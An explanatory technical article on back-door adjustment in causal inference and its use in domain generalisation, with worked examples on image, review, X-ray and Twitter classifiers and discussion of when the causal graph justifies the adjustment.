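# Back-door adjustment for learning domain-invariant features, and why it can rarely be computed exactly

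## Domain shift, confounding and the back-door formula

Back-door adjustment is a formula from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of changing one variable in a system from outside. It removes the influence of a common cause from an observed association by calculating the association separately for each value of the common cause, then averaging the results, weighted by how often each value occurs.

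Machine learning researchers have borrowed the back-door formula for use in domain generalisation, which means training a model on several known environments so that it works in one that was not in its training data. An environment, or domain, is a setting that data come from, such as a hospital, scanner, camera or writing platform. The researchers treat the environment as the common cause and use the formula to justify training features that do not depend on the environment. The "back door" is a kind of path in a causal diagram and is unrelated to backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model.

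### A classifier that learns the landscape

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment that later papers often repeat. Someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network does well on similar photographs but misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to sort green pictures from beige ones. The landscape is a nuisance, meaning a property of the input that varies with the environment and should not decide the label.

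Real systems fail in this way too. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image tagger a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". They then measured the problem using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten of 20 locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures taken on other days at those ten locations, and 41.04% of those taken at nine new locations. The new locations were in the same region and had a similar overall mix of species.

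*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y across environments e, so that P(x, y | e) in training differs from P(x, y | e) in use. According to *Domain Generalization* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2022), domain adaptation allows the developer a few unlabelled examples from the new environment, while domain generalisation allows none.

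Ordinary training makes no use of e. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all n training examples and picks the model f with the lowest average loss ℓ:

minimise (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Suppose pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. In the pooled data, a green background is a very good clue that a picture shows a cow, especially when the animal is small, dark or half out of frame, so a model that ignored it would have a higher loss. The only sign that the clue is unreliable is the difference between the two countries, which is lost when the data are pooled.

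In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from both environments gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. The fit is the best available predictor as long as X₂ remains a noisy copy of Y, but its error can grow without limit in an environment where something else sets X₂.

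Networks learn to use the background even when they don't need it to predict the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studies tasks in which a stable feature, such as the animal's shape, determines the label perfectly. The best predictor on the training data can then ignore the background and is also the best in every other domain, but models trained by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss still rely on the background.

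In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a result of this kind for a two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two input coordinates agree, so the network has to combine them. A third coordinate alone matches the label in all but a small share of examples. When that share shrinks towards zero as the input dimension grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the examples where the shortcut works and to 0 on those where it fails. This happens with about as much data as would suffice to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. When the share of exceptions is constant, their evidence is only preliminary and suggests a milder effect, in which the network eventually learns the true rule as well but doesn't forget the shortcut.

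Larger and newer models still have this problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) lists backgrounds as a particular source of error in CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that match images with text. However, a drop in accuracy at a new location is weak evidence that the background caused it. When Beery and colleagues cropped their pictures to a box around the animal, the error fell, but it was still more than twice as high at the new locations (19.56%) as at the old ones (8.14%). Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change between locations, and the cropped pictures still contain some background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that most of CLIP's errors on a benchmark of animals in unusual settings were confusions between similar classes.

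### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram with one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, with no loops. *The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the textbook example, which has three variables. Hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime, so the graph is sales ← temperature → crime. Sales and crime rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Temperature is a confounder, a variable that influences both of the others and so creates a non-causal association between them.

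Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, model the animal pictures the same way. Their confounder could be the country where someone took the photograph. In Switzerland, cows in green pastures are more common than camels or deserts, so the country influences both the landscape and the animal, and each helps predict the other.

The do-operator represents an intervention. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone set x to a certain value in every case, whereas P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases where x happens to have that value. For example, there is less crime on days with low ice cream sales, but closing all the ice cream shops would not reduce crime. In the graph, intervening on x deletes every arrow that points into x, because the usual causes of x no longer affect it, and leaves all other arrows in place.

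Intervening on the landscape in the animal example would mean physically moving a cow to a desert, as Ilse and colleagues remark. Back-door adjustment is attractive because, under certain conditions, it gives the result of that intervention from existing photographs.

### Pearl's two conditions

The conditions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A path between x and y is any chain of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path is one that begins with an arrow into x, as sales ← temperature → crime does. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls a set of variables Z sufficient for adjustment if it meets two requirements:

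- no variable in Z is a descendant of x, that is, something x influences directly or through other variables;
- Z blocks every path between x and y that contains an arrow into x.

Adjusting for a variable on a path, meaning holding it fixed, usually blocks the path. Among days of equal temperature, ice cream sales don't help predict crime. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. A path with a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider or one of its descendants unblocks it. For example, if a photo library includes only pictures that show a rare animal or a fine landscape, rare animals in the library will tend to appear with dull landscapes, even though the two are unrelated in nature. Adding variables to Z can therefore make an estimate worse.

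The back-door criterion forbids adjusting for descendants of x because doing so can remove part of the effect being measured. If a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment hides the drug's effect. In the domain-generalisation literature, Sheth and colleagues and Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024, *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*) both misstate this condition, forbidding descendants of y where Pearl forbids descendants of x. In the drug example, blood pressure is a cause of recovery, not a descendant of it, so the misprinted rule would allow adjusting for it. That adjustment would remove the part of the drug's effect that runs through blood pressure.

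Z need not contain the common cause itself. In an example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, a patient's social position, which was not recorded, affects both the choice to take a drug and the patient's weight, and weight affects recovery. Adjusting for weight blocks the back-door path drug ← social position → weight → recovery. This helps in domain generalisation, where a hospital's name is at best a proxy for whatever about the hospital matters. Adjusting for the name is enough if doing so blocks the back-door paths.

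### Deriving the formula

The simplest graph with a confounder has the edges e → x, e → y and x → y. The environment e is not a descendant of x, and it blocks the only back-door path, x ← e → y. P_m denotes the distribution after the intervention, which removes the arrow from e to x. The derivation in Pearl, Glymour and Jewell takes four steps.

1. P(y | do(x)) = P_m(y | x), by definition.
2. P_m(y | x) = Σ_e P_m(y | x, e) P_m(e | x), by the law of total probability.
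3. P_m(e | x) = P_m(e), because without the arrow from e to x, and with y left out of account, nothing connects the two.
4. P_m(e) = P(e) and P_m(y | x, e) = P(y | x, e), because the intervention changes neither how often each environment occurs nor how y responds to x and e.

Together they give the back-door adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_e P(y | x, e) P(e)

Everything on the right comes from data that someone merely observed. The ordinary conditional, which standard training estimates, has almost the same form:

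P(y | x) = Σ_e P(y | x, e) P(e | x)

The adjustment differs from the ordinary conditional only in that it weights each environment by P(e), its share among all examples, instead of P(e | x), its share among the examples that have this x. Under the ordinary conditional, a green picture is more likely to come from Switzerland and therefore more likely to show a cow. Weighting by P(e) removes this effect because Switzerland's weight no longer depends on the picture.

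The two formulas agree when x and e are independent, since P(e | x) then equals P(e). They also agree when P(y | x, e) is the same in every environment, because its average is then the same under any weights. In a photograph, if the shape of the animal, visible in x, fully determines the label, P(y | x, e) does not vary with e and the adjustment changes nothing. A network that uses the background anyway, like those of LaBonte and Muthukumar, does so because of how gradient descent proceeds, and weighting the environments differently in the target does not fix that.

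### A worked example

Suppose a model has to predict whether readers will judge a review to be positive (y = 1). Half of the reviews come from an airline site (e = 0) and half from a restaurant site (e = 1). The feature x is 1 if the review mentions food, which 10% of the airline reviews and 90% of the restaurant reviews do. Reviewers are kinder to restaurants. On both sites, a review that mentions food is more likely to be positive by 0.20. With 1,000 reviews from each site, the invented figures look like this:

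| | Airline site (e = 0) | Restaurant site (e = 1) | Both sites pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of food (x = 0) | 90 positive of 900 (0.10) | 60 positive of 100 (0.60) | 150 positive of 1,000 (0.15) |
| Mentions food (x = 1) | 30 positive of 100 (0.30) | 720 positive of 900 (0.80) | 750 positive of 1,000 (0.75) |

The last column is the ordinary conditional. Of the reviews that mention food, 10% come from the airline site and 90% from the restaurant site, and for the other reviews the shares are the reverse:

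P(y=1 | x=1) = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.75

P(y=1 | x=0) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.15

The gap is 0.60, three times what a mention of food does on either site. The adjustment keeps the same four probabilities and gives each site its overall share of one half:

P(y=1 | do(x=1)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55

P(y=1 | do(x=0)) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35

The adjusted gap is 0.20, which is the effect within each environment. The other 0.40 of the unadjusted gap came from the difference between the sites. At either value of x, the probability that a review is positive is 0.50 higher on the restaurant site. A mention of food raises the probability that the review is from that site from 0.1 to 0.9, an increase of 0.80. The product of 0.50 and 0.80 is 0.40.

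Adjustment can reverse an association as well as shrink it. In the drug trial that Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through, the pooled figures make the drug look harmful. This is because most of the patients who took it were women, who recovered less often than men with or without the drug. Adjusting for gender gives a recovery rate of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it.

Dividing each example's weight by P(x | e), the probability of its feature value in its own environment, gives the same adjusted values. The 30 positive airline reviews that mention food then count ten times each, as 300, and the 720 positive restaurant reviews that mention food count as 800. The total is 1,100 out of 2,000 reviews, or 0.55 again. Half of the total weight in this estimate comes from only 100 reviews, the airline reviews that mention food. If the airline site had no such reviews, P(y | x=1, e=0) would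 be undefined and the sum could not be computed from the data. The formula therefore needs overlap, meaning that every value of x must occur in every environment.

The adjusted values are not forecasts for either site. An airline review that mentions food is positive with probability 0.30. The adjusted value of 0.55 is closer to this than the ordinary conditional probability of 0.75, but still far off. Adjustment helps when the link between x and e changes. Suppose the sites swapped habits, so that 90% of airline reviews and 10% of restaurant reviews mentioned food, while the four probabilities stayed the same. The pooled rates would become 0.35 for reviews that mention food and 0.55 for the rest. The ordinary conditional probabilities from before the swap would be off by 0.40 for both groups, and the adjusted values would be off by 0.20.

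This protection makes predictions less accurate on the original mixture, where the adjusted values are off by 0.20 and the ordinary conditional is exact. Minimising the pooled loss therefore leads away from the adjusted values. In this example, a classifier that reports only the likelier label would give the same labels with either method, since both put reviews that mention food above one half and the others below.

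### The formula as a recipe

Researchers in domain generalisation treat the formula as a training procedure. In their version, x is an image, a text or a feature that a network has computed from one, and e is the environment label supplied with the data. P(y | x, e) is a classifier that takes the environment as a second input, and P(e) is a fixed list of weights.

Wang and colleagues follow this reading closely for product reviews. A classifier might need to know the environment because, in their example, "hot" is praise in "hot-selling books" but a complaint in "a very hot CPU". A language model turns each review into a vector, and a small network extracts from it a feature that is meant to be the same for all kinds of product. The classifier receives this feature together with a learned vector for the domain. It makes one prediction for each training domain, and the method averages these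 predictions with equal weights, P(e) = 1/(number of domains).

Averaging over all the training domains also makes it possible to classify a review from a new site. Such a review has no domain vector of its own, but the sum doesn't require one. This assumes that an average over the old sites is a sensible answer for the new one, and in the example above that average was wrong by 0.25 for each of the two sites it came from.

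The two formulas agree when a feature is domain-invariant. If the feature x has the same distribution in every environment e, it is independent of e, so P(e | x) equals P(e) and the ordinary conditional equals the adjusted one. Wang and colleagues therefore train a model to find a feature for which adjustment makes no difference. Such a feature may not be invariant, however, because the formulas also agree when P(y | x, e) is the same in every environment, however much the feature's distribution varies.

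The back-door formula assumes that images and labels fit a graph in which the domain variable e meets Pearl's conditions, and that e has been recorded. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2021), which deals with recognising the same person across different cameras, sums over factors such as camera view and lighting, but states that listing all of them is almost impossible. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (2022) adds a second variable to the sum for confounders other than the domain. If either variable is unobserved, the formula still holds for the graph, but the probabilities it needs cannot be estimated from the data.

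## When the causal graph permits the adjustment

Papers that propose a method based on the back-door formula often assume a causal graph that satisfies Pearl's conditions. *Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* (2025) treats the style of an image as a common cause of the image and its label. *Bridge* (2026) assumes the same fork, x ← z → y, with an unspecified confounder z. Both also assume that the image causes the label. Whether this is true depends on where the labels came from, and in many datasets the label causes the image instead.

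### Where the label comes from

Sometimes a label records what people decided after seeing the input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of product reviews, where y is the number of "helpful" votes. Readers vote because of what the text says, so x causes y. Product type affects the text, and it also affects the votes if book buyers are quicker to call a review helpful. With product type as e, this is the graph from which the formula was derived, so the adjustment is valid as long as nothing else confounds x and y.

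The adjustment has an effect here only because e influences y directly. If one team labels every image by the same rules and sees only the image, e affects y only through x. P(y | x, e) is then the same in every environment, and the adjustment gives the ordinary conditional P(y | x). If hospitals apply their own diagnostic thresholds, the graph again has an arrow from e to y.

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a different graph, even for images that people label by eye. Two sets of hidden factors generate an image: core factors, which a person relies on to name the object, and non-core factors, such as background and pose. The core factors also cause the label, but no arrow runs from the image to the label. The back-door path x ← core factors → y does not pass through the environment e, so adjusting for e can't block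 it. The two graphs differ over when the intervention happens, because editing a photograph can change its label only if the edit is made before the annotator sees it.

In medical imaging the label often causes the input. If y is the disease itself, rather than a radiologist's report on the image, then the disease causes the shadow on the X-ray, and predicting y from x is called anti-causal. The arrow from y to x is itself a back-door path, and it has no intermediate variable to adjust for. Altering the X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has the disease, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y).

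The formula still produces a number. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B have the disease. At both, a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with a shadow is then ill with probability 0.50 at A and 0.90 at B, and the adjustment gives

0.50 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.70

The ordinary conditional probability is 0.79, and the probability under the intervention is 0.30, the overall rate of disease. The 0.70 might be a usable forecast for a third hospital, but it isn't a causal effect.

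Selection causes a different problem. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and score will be associated in the data even if they are unrelated among films in general. Inclusion is a collider because both genre and score affect it, and a dataset of only included films conditions on it.

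Adjusting for the environment can block the path that selection opens and still give the wrong answer. Suppose x does cause y, and an archive keeps every helpful review of electronics but only a quarter of the unhelpful ones. If half of all electronics reviews with feature x are helpful, the share in the archive is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. The archive therefore gives the wrong P(y | x, e) for electronics, and no choice of weights P(e) fixes that error. Correcting it requires knowing how reviews were selected for the archive.

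Finally, y may stand for the model's own output. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the label y, which the core factors cause, from the prediction ŷ, which the image causes. A trained network computes ŷ from x alone, so the environment affects the prediction only through e → x → ŷ. There is no back-door path, P(ŷ | x, e) equals P(ŷ | x), and the adjustment changes nothing, whatever the weights.

A network that labels a cow on a beach "seashore" is therefore not confounded in this sense. The sand in the picture causes the output, so an adjustment that preserves causal effects would preserve this one. Confounding in the training data explains why the network learned to use the sand, but that confounding concerns y rather than the network's output.

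The exception is a classifier that takes the environment e as a second input, like the review classifier of Wang and colleagues. Its output depends on e, so averaging over e does change it. The same arithmetic produces a partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's output varies with one feature, averaged over the others. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that such a plot shows a direct effect on the model's output. According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), the plot also estimates an effect on the real outcome only if the other features meet the back-door criterion. Likewise, averaging a network's outputs over environments estimates a causal effect on labels only if the environment meets that criterion.

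### Whole inputs and learned features

For a photograph of a cow on grass, the intervention in P(y | do(x)) sets the whole photograph, including the grass. Adjusting for the environment removes what the picture reveals about the country, but it does not separate the cow from the grass. The methods require the effect of a feature, such as the animal's shape, and a feature has its own back-door paths.

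In Zhang and colleagues' graph, the core factors are the only cause of the label, so no back-door path connects them to it. If a network had already isolated the core factors, the adjustment would change nothing. The background has a back-door path to the label through whatever links backgrounds to animals. Adjusting for the country blocks this path only if the country fully explains that link. If cows stand on grass more often than camels do in every country, the background still predicts the animal there, and it still does after averaging over countries.

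The network computes a learned feature from the picture, so changing the feature's value inside the network can't change the animal it shows. The intervention do(feature) is meaningful for the label only if the feature tracks a property of the world that causes the label.

*Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have been drawing the wrong causal graph. In the graph of data generation, a digit's shape and colour cause the image. In the graph of representation learning, the network computes an invariant feature c (the digit) and a spurious feature s (the colour) from the image x, so c ← x → s. The paper assumes that c causes the label y and considers two explanations for the association between s and y.

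If a hidden common cause l links them, the path c ← x → s ← l → y has a collider at s and is already blocked. The feature c then needs no adjustment, and adjusting for s would introduce a bias by opening the path. The alternative is that s and y both feed into the embedding, the network's internal summary of the example. Holding the embedding fixed opens the path c ← x → s → embedding ← y, and adjusting for s closes it:

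P(y | do(c)) = Σ_s P(y | c, s) P(s)

Qin and colleagues choose the second explanation because ordinary training fails on coloured digits when 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green. They expect training to succeed under the first explanation because c and y are unconfounded there. That doesn't follow, because a network can use the colour whenever it predicts the label, whether or not the effect of the digit is confounded.

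Their collider also requires the true label to be an input to each example's embedding. Labels shape the network's weights during training, but the network computes a new image's embedding without a label. The formula above also doesn't include the embedding, and unless the embedding is held fixed, the path through it stays closed and the adjustment is unnecessary.

Their method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 72.3% to 73.4% with one base method and from 74.0% to 74.8% with another. It weights each example by 1/P(c | s), which weakens the association between c and s under either graph, so the gain is poor evidence that the collider graph is correct. Their distinction between the two graphs is still useful, as is their warning that adjusting for the same variable can remove bias under one graph and create it under another.

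### Which invariance follows from which graph

In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) first define what a feature should ignore, then work out what such a feature looks like in the data. Their main example is a system that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

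They write z for nuisance factors like these, which affect the photograph and don't cause the disease but are associated with it, for example if staff leave the light on more often for patients who see badly. An unobserved common cause u produces the association. The distribution of u changes between environments, while all the causal relationships stay the same.

Let x(z) be the photograph as it would have been with the nuisance factors set to z. A feature φ is counterfactually invariant if

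φ(x(z)) = φ(x(z′)) for all z and z′

Nobody can check this directly, because each photograph was taken under only one set of conditions. However, Wang and Veitch prove that the kind of shift they define fits only three families of graphs, each of which implies a testable independence. Below, ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Graph | Example | What holds for an invariant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: y causes x | Retinal photographs, which both the disease and the lighting affect | φ(x) ⊥ e, given y |
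| Confounded outcome: the invariant part of x causes y, and u also affects y directly | Reviews and helpfulness votes, where upbeat people write differently and vote more generously | φ(x) ⊥ e |
| Confounded descendant: the invariant part of x causes y, and u affects y only through it | Medical tests that reflect both causes and effects of a disease, in hospitals with different patients | y ⊥ e, given φ(x) |

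The last two rows give the two conditions under which the adjusted and ordinary conditionals agree. In the anti-causal graph, neither has to hold. The shadow in the X-ray example satisfies the first row, since it appears on 90% of ill patients' X-rays and 10% of healthy patients' X-rays at both hospitals. But it appears on 18% of all X-rays at A and 50% at B, and a patient whose X-ray shows it is ill with probability 0.50 at A and 0.90 at B. A method that uses the back-door formula to justify requiring φ(x) ⊥ e would wrongly penalise this feature.

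Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong independence may increase dependence on the nuisance. Here, the penalty could do so if the network satisfied φ(x) ⊥ e, while still predicting the disease, by using a lower threshold for shadows at A so that it detected them equally often at both hospitals. The network would then have to identify the hospital from the image, perhaps by the camera.

Veitch and colleagues saw such an increase in an experiment on Amazon reviews. The model predicted from a review's text whether the product was tagged "Clothing". This is an anti-causal task, because the product determines the text. The nuisance was sentiment, with the star rating as a proxy. One penalty made the distribution of the model's outputs similar for positive and negative reviews overall, and another did so separately within each label. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in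 the reviews. The within-label penalty, which matches the graph, made predictions more stable under the swap, while the overall penalty made them less stable.

Wang and Veitch ran a smaller test with invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. It looks for a feature on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment, a weaker condition than the one in the table's last row. Each input had two parts, the first of which matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. The second matched it 80% to 95% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test environment. When the label caused both parts and its frequency differed between environments, the method failed. With the first part positive, flipping the second moved the score from 2.53 to −0.93, which reversed the prediction. Reweighting the examples to equalise label frequencies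 fixed this, changing the two scores to 1.16 and 1.08. When the first part caused the label instead, the original method worked, but the reweighted one scored every input 0.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence constraint is valid for every kind of shift. They also measured how much the choice of constraint affects accuracy, using photographs of toys in which the lighting depended on the toy's category. The constraint implied by the graph, independence from lighting given both label and environment, gave 85.4% accuracy in an unseen environment, while three other constraints gave between 72.7% and 79.7%. The best of those three conditioned on label but not environment, and the omission mattered because each environment contained different toys.

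Even the right constraint does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. Suppose a picture's background is equally often light or dark, and the picture also records the result of a fair coin toss. A feature indicates whether the two match, with light paired with heads and dark with tails. This feature is statistically independent of the background, yet it changes every time the background does. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses a model of this kind and proves that no set of independences bounds how often a binary feature would change. It also proves that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it depends solely on variables that the nuisance does not affect. If this carries over to images, and lighting affects every pixel, then only a constant feature would be strictly invariant to lighting.

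### Using the formula when the graph is uncertain

A developer may not know which graph applies and may be unable to tell from the data. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) train a feature while measuring how far it violates each of the three independences, and give the most weight to the one it violates least. They applied this to PACS, a benchmark of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, leaving out one style at a time. The method selected the confounded-descendant graph when photographs or cartoons were left out, and the anti-causal graph when paintings or sketches were. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected even the best-fitting independence at the 5% level.

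Background knowledge can help. Kaur and colleagues point out that the type of relationship between a nuisance and the label is easier to find out than the full graph, and that for common shifts, knowing the type is enough to choose a constraint. People who collected a dataset usually know whether the label came before or after the input, and how examples came to be included.

The best defence of the formula doesn't depend on a causal claim. Σ_e P(y | x, e) P(e) is exactly the right prediction for a population in which the environments keep their shares, P(y | x, e) stays the same in each, and x no longer gives any information about e. This follows from the law of total probability, whichever way the arrows in the causal graph point. If a developer doesn't know how inputs will be related to environments in future, it is reasonable not to use x as a clue to the environment.

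The weak point is the assumption that P(y | x, e) stays the same while the distribution of x changes. This is plausible when x causes y, but it fails in the X-ray example. When the disease becomes more common, so do shadows, and a shadow becomes stronger evidence of disease, so P(y | x, e) changes too.

The choice of graph matters less when each label is equally common in every environment. An invariant feature in the anti-causal graph then satisfies all three independences, because φ(x) ⊥ e given y, together with y ⊥ e, makes the feature and the label jointly independent of e. The adjusted and ordinary conditionals agree, and penalising differences in the feature's distribution does no harm. When label frequencies are equal in Wang and Veitch's test, the anti-causal and confounded-descendant graphs both fit the data, and both versions of the method give the same predictor. Label frequencies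 are easy to check, but equalising them by reweighting is risky, as the scores of 0 in the other version of the test show.

Some methods that cite the formula also have a justification that doesn't depend on the graph. *Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* describes a form of data augmentation that gives training images the styles of other images. Wang and Veitch prove that augmentation can recover the best invariant predictor under all three graphs if the transformations cover every value of the nuisance and change nothing else. The proof also requires either that the model give the same output for all versions of an image or that the association between nuisance and label be purely spurious. Real transformations rarely cover every value, and some change more than the nuisance. In bird classification, for example, a changed colour may indicate a different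 species.

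## Computing the adjustment when environments are labelled

When every training example is labelled with its environment e, the back-door formula needs only two estimates, P(y | x, e) and P(e). *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) turned the formula into an algorithm for classifying text. The algorithm replaces e with a confounder z, such as the writer's gender, which the developer knows for the training texts but not for the texts the model will classify later.

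### Fitting first and averaging afterwards

The algorithm has five steps.

1. Turn each text into a list x of ones and zeros, one for each word in the vocabulary, to record which words the text contains.
2. Append two numbers that encode the confounder: (v, 0) if z = 0 and (0, v) if z = 1. The constant v is 1 by default.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts y from the extended list. This gives an estimate of P(y | x, z).
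4. Estimate P(z) by the share of training texts with each value of z.
5. To classify a new text, compute the prediction once with z = 0 and once with z = 1, then average the two with the weights P(z).

The fitted model has the form

P(y = 1 | x, z) = σ(β₀ + Σ_j β_j x_j + v γ_z)

where σ converts a score into a probability, β_j is the weight of word j and γ_z is the weight of the confounder. Each word has one weight, whatever the value of z. The model therefore can't represent a word like "hot" in Wang and colleagues' example, which is praise for a book and a complaint about a CPU. In return, it can make a prediction for a combination of words and confounder that never occurred in training, by assuming that a word counts for as much in one group as in the other.

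The order of fitting and averaging matters. Let g(x, e) be any classifier that takes the environment as an input, and let f(x) = Σ_e P(e) g(x, e) be its average over environments. If the developer first trains g on the observed labels with cross-entropy loss, then with enough data and a flexible model, g(x, e) approaches P(y | x, e), and f(x) approaches the adjusted prediction.

Suppose the developer instead puts the sum inside the network and applies the loss to f. The value f(x) is the same whichever environment an example came from, because the sum runs over all environments every time. Among examples with the same x, the expected loss is

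−Σ_y P(y | x) log f_y(x)

where f_y(x) is the probability that the average assigns to label y. The minimum is at f_y(x) = P(y | x), which is the ordinary conditional. A flexible g can always reach this minimum, for example by ignoring e, so the fixed weights P(e) have no influence on what f converges to.

In the airline and restaurant example, 75% of the reviews that mention food are positive. For these reviews, the adjusted prediction of 0.55 has an average loss of 0.65, while a prediction of 0.75 has an average loss of 0.56. Training the average to minimize this loss therefore moves it from 0.55 to 0.75. This loss doesn't determine the separate predictions for the two sites, since 0.5 and 1.0 give the same average as 0.75 and 0.75.

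A formula alone doesn't show whether a method applies the loss before or after summing. *Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences* (2024) treats the speaker as the confounder. It writes the ordinary conditional with the weights P(z | x), and the adjusted version with weights based on each speaker's share of the training data. A network could contain the adjusted formula exactly and still learn the ordinary conditional if the loss is applied to the sum.

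Notation can also make an adjusted prediction look unadjusted. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, average with the weights P(z) but call the result p(y | x), which would require the weights P(z | x). Since they fit the model before averaging, they still estimate the adjusted prediction.

### Why words that track the confounder lose weight

It may seem odd that two extra columns can change a model with thousands of words. Landeiro and Culotta start from the case of ordinary linear regression. Suppose that

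y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + noise

and that z itself varies with x as z = δ₀ + δ₁x + noise. If the analyst leaves z out, the fitted weight of x becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁. The extra term β₂δ₁ is called omitted variable bias. It is the strength of the link between confounder and label, multiplied by the strength of the link between confounder and feature. In the review example, this bias is the 0.40 by which the unadjusted gap exceeded the effect within each site, and including z in the regression removes it.

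Text complicates this because many words carry overlapping information. Training has to divide weight among them, with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If most New Yorkers in the training data are men, words such as "makeup" and "bestie" help to predict Los Angeles, but only because they suggest that the writer is a woman. A column that records gender is a more reliable predictor, so the optimiser gives it a large weight and the gender words small ones.

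A larger constant v lets the gender column account for more of the association. To add b to the score, the column needs a weight of b/v, which adds b²/v² to the penalty. With v = 10, this term is a hundredth of what it is with v = 1.

Landeiro and Culotta inspected the weights of a model trained to predict whether a Twitter user lives in New York or Los Angeles, using data in which 90% of the New Yorkers were men. Adjustment with v = 10 shrank the weights of the ten words most closely associated with gender almost to zero. The weights of the ten words most closely associated with location, such as "brooklyn", "dodgers" and "freeway", shrank only slightly.

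They also counted the words whose weight had one sign in a model of the whole dataset and the opposite sign in separate models for men and women. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell's drug trial example shows the same kind of reversal. As the association between gender and city became more extreme, the share of reversed words rose quickly with the other methods but stayed roughly constant with v = 10.

### Gains when the confounder shifts, and the price when it does not

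To test robustness, Landeiro and Culotta collected the tweets of 6,000 users, with equal numbers of men and women in each city. They drew training and test sets in which the share of men who lived in New York ranged from 10% to 90%, while the overall shares of each gender and each city stayed fixed. The two sets differed most when the association between gender and city reversed from one to the other.

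Plain logistic regression was about 85% accurate without a mismatch and about 60% accurate at the most extreme mismatches. At those extremes, the adjusted model was about 20 points more accurate with v = 10 and about 5 points more accurate with v = 1. Without a mismatch, adjusting with v = 10 lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

One rival method, a useful check on the theory, predicts y and z jointly from the text and then sums the probabilities over z. By the law of total probability, the sum is P(y | x), so this method targets the ordinary conditional even though it uses the confounder labels. It was up to 30 points less accurate than the strong adjustment, and worse than plain logistic regression. Landeiro and Culotta later suggested that the joint model needs more data.

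Another alternative, subsampling, discards examples until every combination of y and z is equally common. It matched the strong adjustment on the Twitter data. On film reviews, where the confounder was whether the film was horror, it scored about ten points below the other methods because some combinations were rare, so it had to discard most of the data.

Two other tests used natural shifts. One used speeches from the Canadian parliament, where the Liberals governed in one of the periods studied and the Conservatives in the other. A model trained to identify parties from speeches can therefore wrongly associate the language of government with one party. Subsampling did best with only five training examples from the later parliament, but the adjusted model outperformed it once there were 58.

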